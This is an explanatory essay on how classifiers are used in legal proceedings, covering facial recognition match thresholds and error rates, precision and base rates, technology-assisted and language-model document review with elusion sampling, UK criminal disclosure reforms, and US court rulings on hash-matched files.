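# Machine classification in legal proceedings: what may be automated, what experts may say, and what people must decide

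## The jobs a classifier can do in a legal case, and how its errors are counted

Machine classification in legal proceedings means using software, called a classifier, to put documents, images, voices, DNA samples or people into categories that matter to a case. The classifier gives each item a label, such as "relevant", "match" or "high risk", or a score for how well the item fits the label. Lawyers use classifiers to pick relevant documents out of very large collections. Police use them to identify people from images of their faces, and some police forces and courts use them to estimate whether a person will offend again. How far to rely on a classifier's output in a case depends on how often the classifier errs and on what will happen to someone if nobody notices the error.

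### One photograph, five jobs

Suppose a shop's camera has recorded the face of a thief whom nobody recognises. A British police officer can request a retrospective facial recognition search, in which software compares the face with photographs that police took of people on arrest. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million of these custody photographs, according to the journalists Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The software returns a list of faces, with the most similar at the top.

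The most limited use of the list is to send the item to a person, which is called triage. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a newer algorithm describes the routine. A specially trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again and considers it with the rest of the evidence. The operator can reject a wrong face in a few seconds, but a face missing from the list is a more serious error because nobody will look at it. A long list of mostly wrong faces can therefore still be good for this purpose.

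The output can also start an investigation by making a named person a suspect, and an error may then bring officers to an innocent person's door. Ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi or phone records or looking at the footage again, can still catch the mistake if somebody does it. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, recount that a trial judge in Ohio likened a face match to a statement from an anonymous informant, which is about the right level of trust for this job. In passages of a 2026 report reproduced in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, the police inspectorate for England and Wales similarly described the results as "intelligence rather than evidence" and found that some investigators did not know this. A match does not meet the legal requirement for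 identification evidence, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that roughly a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

A prosecutor might want a jury to hear that software matched the defendant to a photograph. Jurors cannot investigate the match themselves. If they believe a false match, an innocent person may go to prison, and the error cannot be corrected until an appeal. Whoever presents the match therefore needs to show how the system performs on similar photographs and to call a witness who can answer questions about it.

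A judge may instead use the output as one consideration among several in making a decision. This happens when police cite a photograph match in a warrant application. More often, the classifier scores a person's risk, and the judge uses the score in deciding bail or sentence. Errors here take away days or years of liberty, and some are never discovered, because when a judge detains someone over a high score, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

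Finally, the output can settle the matter. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a face-matching phone app called Mobile Fortify. Common Dreams quoted Representative Bennie Thompson as saying that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, one that allows an officer to ignore a birth certificate. Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, does not treat a match as definitive and checks identity documents where there is a problem, according to a letter from campaign groups that EPIC (2025) published. The app makes mistakes, and under the rule Thompson described, an officer may ignore the document that would expose one. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony that the app returned two different names for one detained woman in Oregon, both wrong.

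### From a score to a label

The designers of a classifier usually choose the categories and the features that describe each item, and an algorithm then learns from labelled examples how to predict the category from the features. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that many classifiers compute a score for each new item and assign the label if the score is above a threshold.

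A classifier's score may look like a probability without being one. When a Jacksonville deputy searched for a car theft suspect, a facial recognition system identified Jalil Richardson of North Carolina with "85 percent accuracy", according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The match was false. The 85% was most likely a similarity score, which is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. The same score can also mean different things in different companies' algorithms.

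Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for the algorithm that the Police National Database uses. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in a reference collection of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not. They counted the results at five thresholds.

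| Threshold | Person not in the collection: search returned someone else | Person in the collection: search missed them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | none | 8.1% |

With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%, but all of these searches were for people in the collection. Without a threshold, a search for somebody who is not in the collection still returns a list of faces, all of them wrong.

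The averages also hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women, so the overall rate of 2.7% is not close to the rate for any of them. At 0.90, there were no false alarms for any group, but the search found only 87% of the Black subjects who were in the collection, compared with 98% of the Asian subjects.

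The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a person has to judge that because no measurement can settle it. The National Police Chiefs' Council made that judgment for the Police National Database. In 2024, after an earlier laboratory review had found the demographic differences, the council raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey found from the council's documents that the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks. The council and the Home Office both refused to tell them which threshold was in force. Biometric Update reported that the Home Office has adopted a recommended threshold of 0.64 for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, but that police can use a lower one without asking a judge.

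Durham Constabulary faced a similar choice with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it launched in 2017 to help officers decide what to do with people in custody. HART sorted people into high, moderate and low risk. Senior officers helped decide beforehand that missing a future serious offender was worse than wrongly labelling somebody high risk, and the designers built that preference into the model. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the tool made roughly two "cautious" errors for every "dangerous" one. That policy may have been sensible, but a magistrate who saw only the words "high risk" could not have known that the police had accepted more false high-risk labels in order to miss fewer serious offenders.

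### Why "95% accurate" is not enough

Four quantities do most of the work in judging a classifier:

- **Recall** is the share of the items that truly belong to the category that the classifier finds.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of the items that do not belong that it flags anyway.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right.
- **Base rate** is how common the category is among all the items examined.

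Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its recall is high and its false alarm rate is low. If a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2% is run on 100,000 items, of which 1,000 belong to the category, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 99,000. Only 950 of its 2,930 flags are right, so its precision is about 32%.

If the classifier stays exactly as it is and only the base rate changes, the precision moves a long way:

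| Items that belong, out of 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |

In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A witness who tells a court that a system is "95% accurate" is probably reporting its recall. The court usually needs the precision, which nobody can work out from the recall alone. Overall accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is no better. It is 98% in the example with 1,000 true items, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%.

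Whether 32% is a bad result depends on the job. It may be very good for triage, because people read 2,930 items instead of 100,000 and lose only 50 of the ones they wanted. It would be a disaster as grounds for treating each flagged person as guilty. The arithmetic also shows one reason police need other evidence. If they have good grounds to think the culprit is one of twenty people, the base rate among those twenty is 5%, and a flag from the same classifier is right about 71% of the time.

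In a face search, the base rate is the share of submitted pictures that show someone in the database. Suppose it is half. At a threshold of 0.80, by the laboratory's figures, 1,000 searches would then return the right person about 495 times and only a wrong person about 14 times, so 97% of the apparent hits would be correct. If the base rate is one in twenty, the figures are about 50 and 26, and 66% of the hits are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces that 66% to 14%. Real searches probably do worse, because the laboratory used mostly good photographs and a collection about a hundredth the size of the national one, and a bigger collection contains more lookalikes. The true base rate is hard to find out. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner put the share of searches that produced no match or lead at almost 98%, but some of those failed because the images were poor, not because the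 person was missing from the database.

A published error rate depends on which total the errors are divided by. In a trial in Western Australia, police cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* noted that police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is nearly 4%, which is the figure that matters to someone an officer has just stopped. London's Metropolitan Police did better on the same measure in 2024–25, when 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts were true, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Neither set of figures covers the wanted people who walked past a camera without setting off an alert, so neither gives the recall.

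These rates all come from tests, and they apply to a case only if its material resembles the test material. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, a test needs enough items, none of which the designers used in training, from the same kind of source as the items the classifier will later handle. A spam filter that worked on emails from 1995 might fail on emails from 2017. A face-matching system that does well on clear portraits may do much worse on a grainy still from a shop's security camera.

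### The legal terms

The **fact-finder** is the judge, jury, magistrate or tribunal that decides what happened. **Admissibility** is whether the fact-finder may hear a piece of evidence, and **weight** is how much that evidence counts. Lawal and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, scientific evidence needs a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis" to be admitted, but juries and magistrates may give it as much or as little weight as they like. A ruling that a classifier's output is admissible therefore does not mean the court has found it correct.

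Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard. An **expert witness** may also give opinions, because they have specialist knowledge that the fact-finder lacks. Some experts express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one account is true than if the rival account is true. Lawyers disagree about what an expert may say beyond that.

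The **burden of proof** determines which side must prove a point, and the **standard of proof** determines how firmly. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must generally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and police need less than that to open an inquiry. A flag from a classifier with 32% precision does not meet even the civil standard by itself, but it could be a fair reason to investigate.

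English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Lawal and colleagues argued in April 2025 that in practice this leaves the accused to show a fault, and they wanted the burden moved to the prosecution. But even proof that a classifier was working properly does not show that its answer was right. The laboratory's face-matching system was working properly when it returned a stranger in 32.6% of searches at the lowest threshold.

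**Disclosure** is the duty to hand material to the other side. In civil cases it mostly concerns relevant documents, and in criminal cases it includes material the prosecution holds that might help the defence. A defendant implicated by a face match would want to see the match threshold, the test results and the other faces on the list of possible matches.

### Statistical categories and legal ones

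Even a correct label may not be the one the law requires. HART's "high risk" label was a forecast that the person would commit a new serious offence within two years. The model was trained on Durham's own records of 104,000 custody events, so it could learn only from offences the force knew about. Its inputs included age, criminal history and the first part of the postcode. An English judge deciding under the Sentencing Act 2020 whether an offender is dangerous asks instead whether there is a significant risk of serious harm to the public from further offences of specified kinds. A forecast could be relevant to that question, but it does not answer it. Even if postcodes predict offending well, a judge would struggle to justify a longer sentence by pointing to one.

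"Match" has the same problem. It means that two images scored above a threshold. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person normally do. Before a "match" can identify the offender, somebody has to establish that both images show the same person, and then that this person committed the crime.

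The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville case in which the second step failed. An undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received photographs from a man who was trying to meet her. Police ran them through facial recognition and got the name of a supermarket assistant manager. A judge signed the warrant, deputies arrested the manager at work, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children. The photographs were of him, but somebody else had copied them from the internet and sent them under a false identity. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. A better algorithm would not have helped him, because it would have returned the same name, and the officers needed to find out who was using the account.

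## Sorting documents for disclosure

A large company holds more email than any team of lawyers can read. When it has to disclose relevant documents in a civil case, its lawyers often use a classifier to sort its files first. They call this technology-assisted review, and judges have accepted it more fully than any other use of classifiers in legal proceedings. The software can still wrongly exclude a document that would have won the case for the other side. Lawyers and judges accept that risk mainly because a party can estimate how many relevant documents its review has missed.

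### The procedure

A typical review has seven steps:

1. The lawyers define relevance. They write down the issues in dispute and give examples of documents that count and documents that don't. They usually also shrink the collection by removing duplicates and keeping only certain people's files, dates or search terms.
2. They train or instruct the software. In the older method, lawyers label a sample of documents and the software learns from the labels. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can work from written instructions instead. These instructions, called a prompt, look much like the guidance a firm gives its junior reviewers.
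3. The software scores every document and ranks the collection. Some systems update the ranking as people review more documents.
4. The lawyers choose a cut-off, usually by setting a target for recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds.
5. People read the documents above the cut-off. They take out the irrelevant ones and hold back any that the law allows the client to keep confidential.
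6. People also read a random sample of the documents below the cut-off. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.
7. The lawyers hand over the relevant documents and tell the other side how they found them. Parties still fight about how much they have to tell.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the older method as software ranking documents for an attorney to judge, which is true only of documents above the cut-off. Nobody reads the documents below it, apart from the sample, so a low score is enough to keep a document from the other side. Parties have been leaving out unread documents based on a model's predictions since courts first approved the method in 2012, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

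### Measuring what the review missed

Suppose a collection holds one million documents. People read the 200,000 that the software ranked highest and find 80,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 2,400 documents from the 800,000 below the cut-off and find 24 relevant ones.

The elusion rate is 24 ÷ 2,400, or 1%. If the rest of the discarded pile resembles the sample, it contains about 8,000 relevant documents, so:

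recall = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 8,000) ≈ 91%

A different random sample might have contained 18 relevant documents, or 30. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.004

That is 0.4 of a percentage point, so the true elusion rate probably lies between 0.6% and 1.4%.

| Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4,800 | 94% |
| 1.0% | 8,000 | 91% |
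| 1.4% | 11,200 | 88% |

A lawyer who reports a recall of 91% should therefore add that the true figure could be from roughly 88% to 94%. Halving the margin would require reading a sample four times as large, or 9,600 documents, which is not many compared with the 200,000 that people have already read.

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it is easily confused with the share of relevant documents that the review missed. In the example above, the elusion rate is 1%, but the review missed 9% of the relevant documents. The gap grows when relevant documents are rare. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes a July 2026 agreement in James v. Cerebras Systems, a California case. The two sides agreed to sample the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage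 points, and they expected an elusion rate of no more than 3%. The margin is sensible and requires a sample of about 2,400 documents at most, but the 3% ceiling is looser than it looks. In the example above, it would allow 24,000 missed documents and a recall of 77%. If the review had found only 8,000 relevant documents instead of 80,000, the same ceiling would allow a recall of 25%. A party concerned about missed documents should ask for a recall target.

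The calculation also assumes that the human reviewers are right. Suppose they recognise only three in four of the relevant documents they read. The 200,000 documents then contained about 107,000 relevant ones, and the discarded pile contained about 10,700. The review produced 80,000 of about 117,000 relevant documents, or 68%, but the calculation still gives 91% because the reviewers miss the same share in both piles.

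Finally, recall counts every relevant document equally. The 8,000 missed documents might all be calendar invitations, or they might include an email in which a director admits wrongdoing.

### How the courts came to accept it

In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack published evidence in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology that people who read every document can still miss many of the relevant ones. Lawyers used to treat this kind of review as the standard that software had to meet. Grossman and Cormack used five search tasks from a 2009 evaluation exercise, for which both technology-assisted teams and human reviewers had judged documents. The technology-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average, and 85% of what they selected was relevant. The human reviewers found 59%, and only 32% of what they selected was relevant. The comparison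 somewhat favoured the software, because Grossman and Cormack chose the most successful teams, one of which was Cormack's own. The technology is also fifteen years old, so the figures do not describe current software.

A year later, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the method in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, an employment discrimination case in New York. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his statement that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". In 2015, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review if it wants to. In Hyles v. New York City (2016), the plaintiff wanted to make the city use the method instead of keyword searches. Peck thought the plaintiff's method was better but refused to impose it, because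 the party producing the documents chooses how to search for them.

England followed in 2016 with Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property. The parties had agreed to use the software on about three million documents, and the judge, Master Matthews, approved. He saw no evidence that it would be less accurate than people reading the documents or searching by keyword.

Judges have never settled how much the other side may see. In FTC v. Uber, the US Federal Trade Commission complained in 2026 that Uber's review would produce only around 72,000 documents from employees' files. Uber replied that the commission had left out Slack messages and that the total would be about 156,000. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that Judge Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, noting that Uber had to finish by July 13. With 88,000 relevant documents, as in the example, a 75% target would leave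 out 22,000 and an 85% target about 13,000. But Hixson did order Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. This order is useful because if a company's lawyers take too narrow a view of relevance, the software learns it from them. The elusion test won't expose the problem, because the same lawyers judge the documents it samples.

### Language models as reviewers

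*The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) reports that generative AI tools had gone from novelty to regular use in document review by March 2026. The leading decision so far is Schulte v. LinkedIn, in which subscribers to LinkedIn's premium service accuse the company of running a monopoly. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to a review population of 204,444 documents, on which it planned to run Relativity aiR, a language-model product. The product's classification of each document as relevant or not was final. LinkedIn did not train it on labelled examples, and people checked only samples from each category.

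The plaintiffs did not object to generative AI making the final relevance calls, so Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler did not have to decide whether it should. She decided two narrower disputes about the review, both in LinkedIn's favour. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, is therefore using a slightly strong word when it calls this the first federal decision to "accept" generative AI for final relevance calls.

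The plaintiffs first wanted LinkedIn to skip the search strings and run the software on everything. They had a point, because searching first can lower recall. If search strings catch 80% of the relevant documents and the software finds 91% of those, the combined recall is only 73%, but sampling the documents the software discarded would still give an estimate of about 91%. Beeler refused because the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular string was too narrow, and because LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days.

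Beeler also refused the plaintiffs' request for the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. The parties' agreement on electronic documents required them only to disclose whether they were using technology-assisted review, and she counted the language model as a form of it. To get more, the plaintiffs needed to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. ComplexDiscovery notes the awkward result that only LinkedIn can calculate the elusion rate, but the plaintiffs have to find a gap before they can see it. The case is therefore good evidence that a judge will permit this kind of review, but it doesn't show how well the software performed.

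A week later, a different judge in the same district signed the Cerebras agreement, which gives the other side much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted. The parties must disclose the model and its version, the kinds of documents it can't handle, and every prompt. They must also disclose any change to a prompt within three business days. To address the search-string problem, a party that combines two filters must compare the results with and without the combination and let its opponent sample what the filters removed, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

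The two judges may not disagree about whether language-model review needs its own rules, although ACEDS presents the cases as a split on that question. One judge approved terms that both sides wanted, and the other declined to add terms to an existing agreement. The practical lesson is to negotiate the numbers at the start and make the agreement detailed. In the *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an earlier ruling that such a protocol "has to be specific or it doesn't mean anything".

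It is still unsettled whether a party can get the prompts without an agreement. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as confidential legal work, like instructions to human reviewers. However, ACEDS mentions a case in which an expert witness's prompts were open to the other side. The software also writes a reason for each decision and an argument against it, and courts have not yet decided who may read them.

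English judges have been more cautious. In Gormsen v Meta, in December 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI-assisted review. It accepted that the technology could help human reviewers under rigorous checks, but did not go as far as letting the software make the final decisions. It also doubted that language models could handle a case of that size and complexity.

It is hard to measure how well a language model judges relevance, partly because lawyers disagree about relevance themselves. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, had a 2024 model grade answers to questions about contracts. On one set of contracts, its relevance scores correlated with the lawyers' scores at only 0.37, which was still better than the other automated methods they tried. When two lawyers rated 150 answers on a five-point scale, they agreed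 about relevance 53% of the time and about factual correctness 77% of the time. Grading answers is different from sorting emails, and newer models are much better. But no model can closely match a group of lawyers who disagree with each other, so anyone testing a model should first measure how much the lawyers agree.

### Accept, reject or ask a person

With a single cut-off, a document that barely passes gets the same treatment as one with the highest score. Three-way routing uses two thresholds. The software accepts documents above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

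Enguehard and colleagues estimated that lawyers who skipped the answers the model had graded highly would cut their review time by up to 50% on one set of contracts and up to 30% on another. Whether this also reduces errors depends on whether the mistakes really fall in the middle of the range of grades.

Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, tested this on contract clauses, only about 0.6% of which belonged to the category of interest. One version of the classifier found 97.5% of those clauses, but only 17% of the clauses it flagged belonged to the category. Atri then used a practice set to pick two thresholds, leaving clauses that scored between them to people. The aim was for the software to decide as many clauses as possible while getting no more than 2% of them wrong. It got none wrong on the practice set. On new clauses,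 it decided 96.6% by itself and got about 3.2% of those wrong, slightly worse than the 3.0% error rate when a single threshold decided everything.

The 2% limit was also a poor choice for such a rare category, because software that rejected every clause would have met it. For disclosure, the limit should apply to the share of relevant documents that the software rejects, and the lawyers should check it by sampling the rejected documents in the case at hand.

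Lawyers generally decide for themselves which documents are covered by privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. A document's wording often doesn't show whether it is privileged. The LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted the files of an in-house lawyer who had helped negotiate agreements with other companies. Beeler thought the lawyer's internal messages were likely to be overwhelmingly privileged, because the lawyer's job was to give legal advice, but LinkedIn had already agreed to hand over the lawyer's messages to the other companies. Both kinds of message might discuss the same clause in the same words. Software can pick out documents that involve lawyers, but a person has to work out what the lawyer was doing in each one.

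Mistakes about privilege are also hard to undo. Under the Cerebras order, a party that hands over a privileged document keeps the privilege, but its opponent may already have read the document.

The lawyers also remain responsible for the whole search. In US federal cases, a lawyer must certify by signature that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry. The rule has never required lawyers to read every document, but a lawyer who can't explain the prompts, the cut-off and the sampling will have trouble defending that certification.

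### Criminal cases

In England and Wales, prosecutors must give the defence anything from the investigation that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution's case or help the defendant's. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out the steps. Investigators decide what is relevant. A disclosure officer lists the relevant material the prosecution does not plan to use and flags items that may meet this test. The prosecutor then decides what to disclose.

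Searching for material that helps the defence is much harder than most civil searches, because what helps depends on what the defence is, and the police may not know that yet. A commentary on Mondaq describes a hypothetical fraud case with five million documents. Software looking for knowledge of the fraud might easily find messages containing "scheme" or "fake", but the document that helps the defendant could be a dull email whose importance is clear only to someone who knows the rest of the story. Civil opponents also tend to have their own half of the correspondence, which helps them notice when something is missing, whereas a defendant may have no idea what is on a witness's phone.

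The validation arithmetic is also less reassuring here. Suppose the 800,000 discarded documents include one message that would clear the defendant. A random sample of 2,400 has a 0.3% chance of including it. If there were 100 such messages, the chance of seeing even one would be about 26%. Even if the sample contained nothing useful, the pile could still plausibly hold up to 1,000 useful documents. A random sample is good for estimating how many ordinary documents a search has missed, but it will hardly ever include a rare one. To find rare documents, somebody has to search with the defence's account of events in mind, preferably using search terms the defence has suggested.

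### The British reforms

Officers can no longer realistically read every document. The average fraud case contains more than four million, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Reading them at one minute each would take one officer about 67,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work. In 2022/23, officers spent an estimated 532,000 hours on disclosure work and case files that prosecutors later judged to need no further action.

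The barrister Jonathan Fisher KC reviewed the rules for the government and made 45 recommendations in March 2025. In January 2026, *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences* (Jarvis, 2026) promised Parliament a full response by 20 May, but the response came in July. The government agreed to change the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 to make clear that investigators and prosecutors may use technology to find and review material, and are not expected to read every item in every case. It described the technology as an aid to professional judgment and did not change the legal test for disclosure.

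The response gave no date for the new code. For changes that need legislation, ministers said only that they would bring forward proposals "when parliamentary time allows". The July announcement was therefore a promise to change the rules, and officers should not treat them as already changed.

The government also wants software to help write the schedules, the lists of unused material that prosecutors work from. PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, will pilot tools that summarise digital material, with the aim of using them in every force in 2027. The response promises to test such tools in working conditions before any wider adoption, which leaves little time if the pilots go badly. A bad summary could do as much harm as a bad search, because the software might find the crucial message but describe it so blandly that the prosecutor never opens it.

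Critics worry that decisions about relevance will be hidden inside the system. This could happen because the schedules list only relevant material. If software wrongly labels a message irrelevant, the message may appear on no list, and the defence won't know to ask for it. A human officer can make the same mistake, but a barrister can ask the officer about it in court. Mondaq's commentator lists what the defence would need to know about the software: the model, how its makers trained it, the instructions the police gave it, the tests they ran, and whether they kept a record. The police may not know some of this themselves, because a private company built the system.

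Fisher proposed that, in the most complex cases, the prosecution would give the court full details of how it had set up its software. The defence would have to say what it disagreed with and could propose other material to review, and a judge would settle disputes, including whether the defence could use the software itself. The government has agreed only to explore a pilot of this scheme. Fisher also wanted an officer in each Crown Court case to certify that the police had set up the software correctly and used it competently. Police and prosecutors objected, and the government prefers to rely on assurance by the organisation as a whole. That seems a mistake, because even when a force has tested a product thoroughly, an officer can still give it the wrong date range or a careless prompt, and a general certificate will not reveal either error.

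Defenders of the reforms can fairly reply that people miss relevant documents too. Grossman and Cormack's human reviewers missed about 40% of them. Mondaq's commentator, who is unenthusiastic about the software, accepts that in some of the worst recent disclosure failures the police had the material and did not see why it mattered. An officer who searches four million documents by keyword also leaves nearly all of them unread, and usually nobody measures what the search missed.

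This is a good argument for using software, but it doesn't show that any particular product is better than an officer at finding material that helps the defence. When the government accepted the recommendations, it gave no error rates for software or officers. It could get some from old cases. It has agreed that prosecutors should review every case in which the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction over a disclosure failure. Prosecutors know which document the officers missed in those cases, so they could run the software on the original files and see whether it finds that document.

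## Acting on a match or a flag in an investigation

A wrong label in civil disclosure may deprive the other side of a document, but in a criminal investigation it can lead to a person losing their freedom. Police may open a case file, look through private data, apply for a search warrant or make an arrest before anybody has checked the flag. A traffic authority may also send out a fine based on an unchecked flag.

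American law demands more as the steps get harsher. Police can start an inquiry on a bare tip. To search a home or arrest someone they generally need probable cause, which for a search means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in that place. How far a flag goes towards probable cause depends partly on how many false ones the system produces:

expected false matches = number of comparisons × chance that one comparison gives a false match

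### Fingerprints of known images

Google, Microsoft and other companies check the files people upload against records of known child abuse images. No US law requires them to do this, but a company that finds such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the federal appeals court decision in *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

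The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A trained reviewer at the company looks at an image and decides that it appears to show abuse.
2. Software turns the file's data into a short string of characters called a hash, which works as a fingerprint. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the string.
3. The company stores the hash, and software compares the hash of each new upload with the stored ones.
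4. If two hashes match, the company reports the new file. Sometimes a reviewer opens it first, and sometimes nobody does.

In Johnson's case, Google sent nineteen reports covering about 220 files to the national center, which passed them to a police task force. Nobody looked at any of the files until a detective in Washington opened one.

Exact hashes practically never match by accident. MD5, a common type, has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a company compared a trillion uploads with ten million stored hashes, it would make 10^19 comparisons and expect about 3 × 10^-20 accidental matches. Judges have quoted much higher odds of an accidental match. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) collects several figures from earlier cases, including one in fifty billion and one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808. The second number is 2^63, which is the wrong figure for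 MD5. The same company would expect 200 million accidental matches at the first rate and about one at the second. The judges were right that exact hashes are extremely reliable, but lawyers should not copy their numbers.

Any change to a file changes its exact hash, so companies also use software that recognises altered copies. Google's tool for video reports a file if any part of it matches part of a known video, even a slightly modified one. The odds of two different files having the same exact hash are irrelevant to that kind of match. Its error rate depends on how much difference the designers allow, and somebody has to measure it on real files.

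A classifier estimates whether a new picture shows abuse. It can find newly made material, which hash matching cannot, but it can also misread an innocent picture. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google closed his account, and police investigated him but found no crime. An officer who receives a hash match knows that a person has already judged the same picture or a very similar one, but a picture flagged by a classifier may not have been judged by anyone.

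### Whether police may open the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company searches first, police may repeat that search without a warrant. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), delivery staff opened a damaged package and found white powder. The Supreme Court let federal agents look again because they were virtually certain to learn nothing else of significance. In Walter v. United States (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels and called the FBI. Agents needed a warrant to project the films because nobody had watched them.

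Federal appeal courts disagree about which case a hash match resembles when nobody at the company has opened the user's own file.

| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Reddick (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | Miller (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | Wilson (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | Maher (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | Lowers (March 2026) | Yes |
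| Eleventh Circuit | Brillhart (July 2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit | Johnson (July 2026) | Left open |

Judge Newsom, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, reasoned that Google had used a computer so that a second person would not have to confirm what the first had already decided. A computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them. He rejected the comparison with the film labels because software calculates a hash from all of the file's data, whereas anyone can write anything on a label.

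The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) gives two main reasons for the opposite answer. First, the officer learned something new by opening Maher's file. Google knew only that two hashes matched, and it apparently had not kept the original picture, so it could not have described what either file showed. Second, Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A Google reviewer had seen the picture in another file, but Maher had no privacy right in that file, and the judges held that the review could not end his rights in his own copy. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) compares a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may hold but not open, however sure they are of the contents.

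Newsom has the better argument about the facts when a match is exact, because an officer who opens the file will almost certainly see the picture the reviewer saw. The argument about personal rights is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence prosecutors presented. In Brillhart, an investigator and a Google employee testified about hashes and nobody contradicted them. In Lowers, the government told the trial judge that it did not need a hearing. On appeal, its lawyer said the technology's accuracy was better than one in 9.2 quintillion. A judge asked which expert had said so, but no expert in the case had, and the figure came from other cases. Google had also stated in Lowers that its software finds "exact or very similar" images, so the odds for exact hashes might not have applied.

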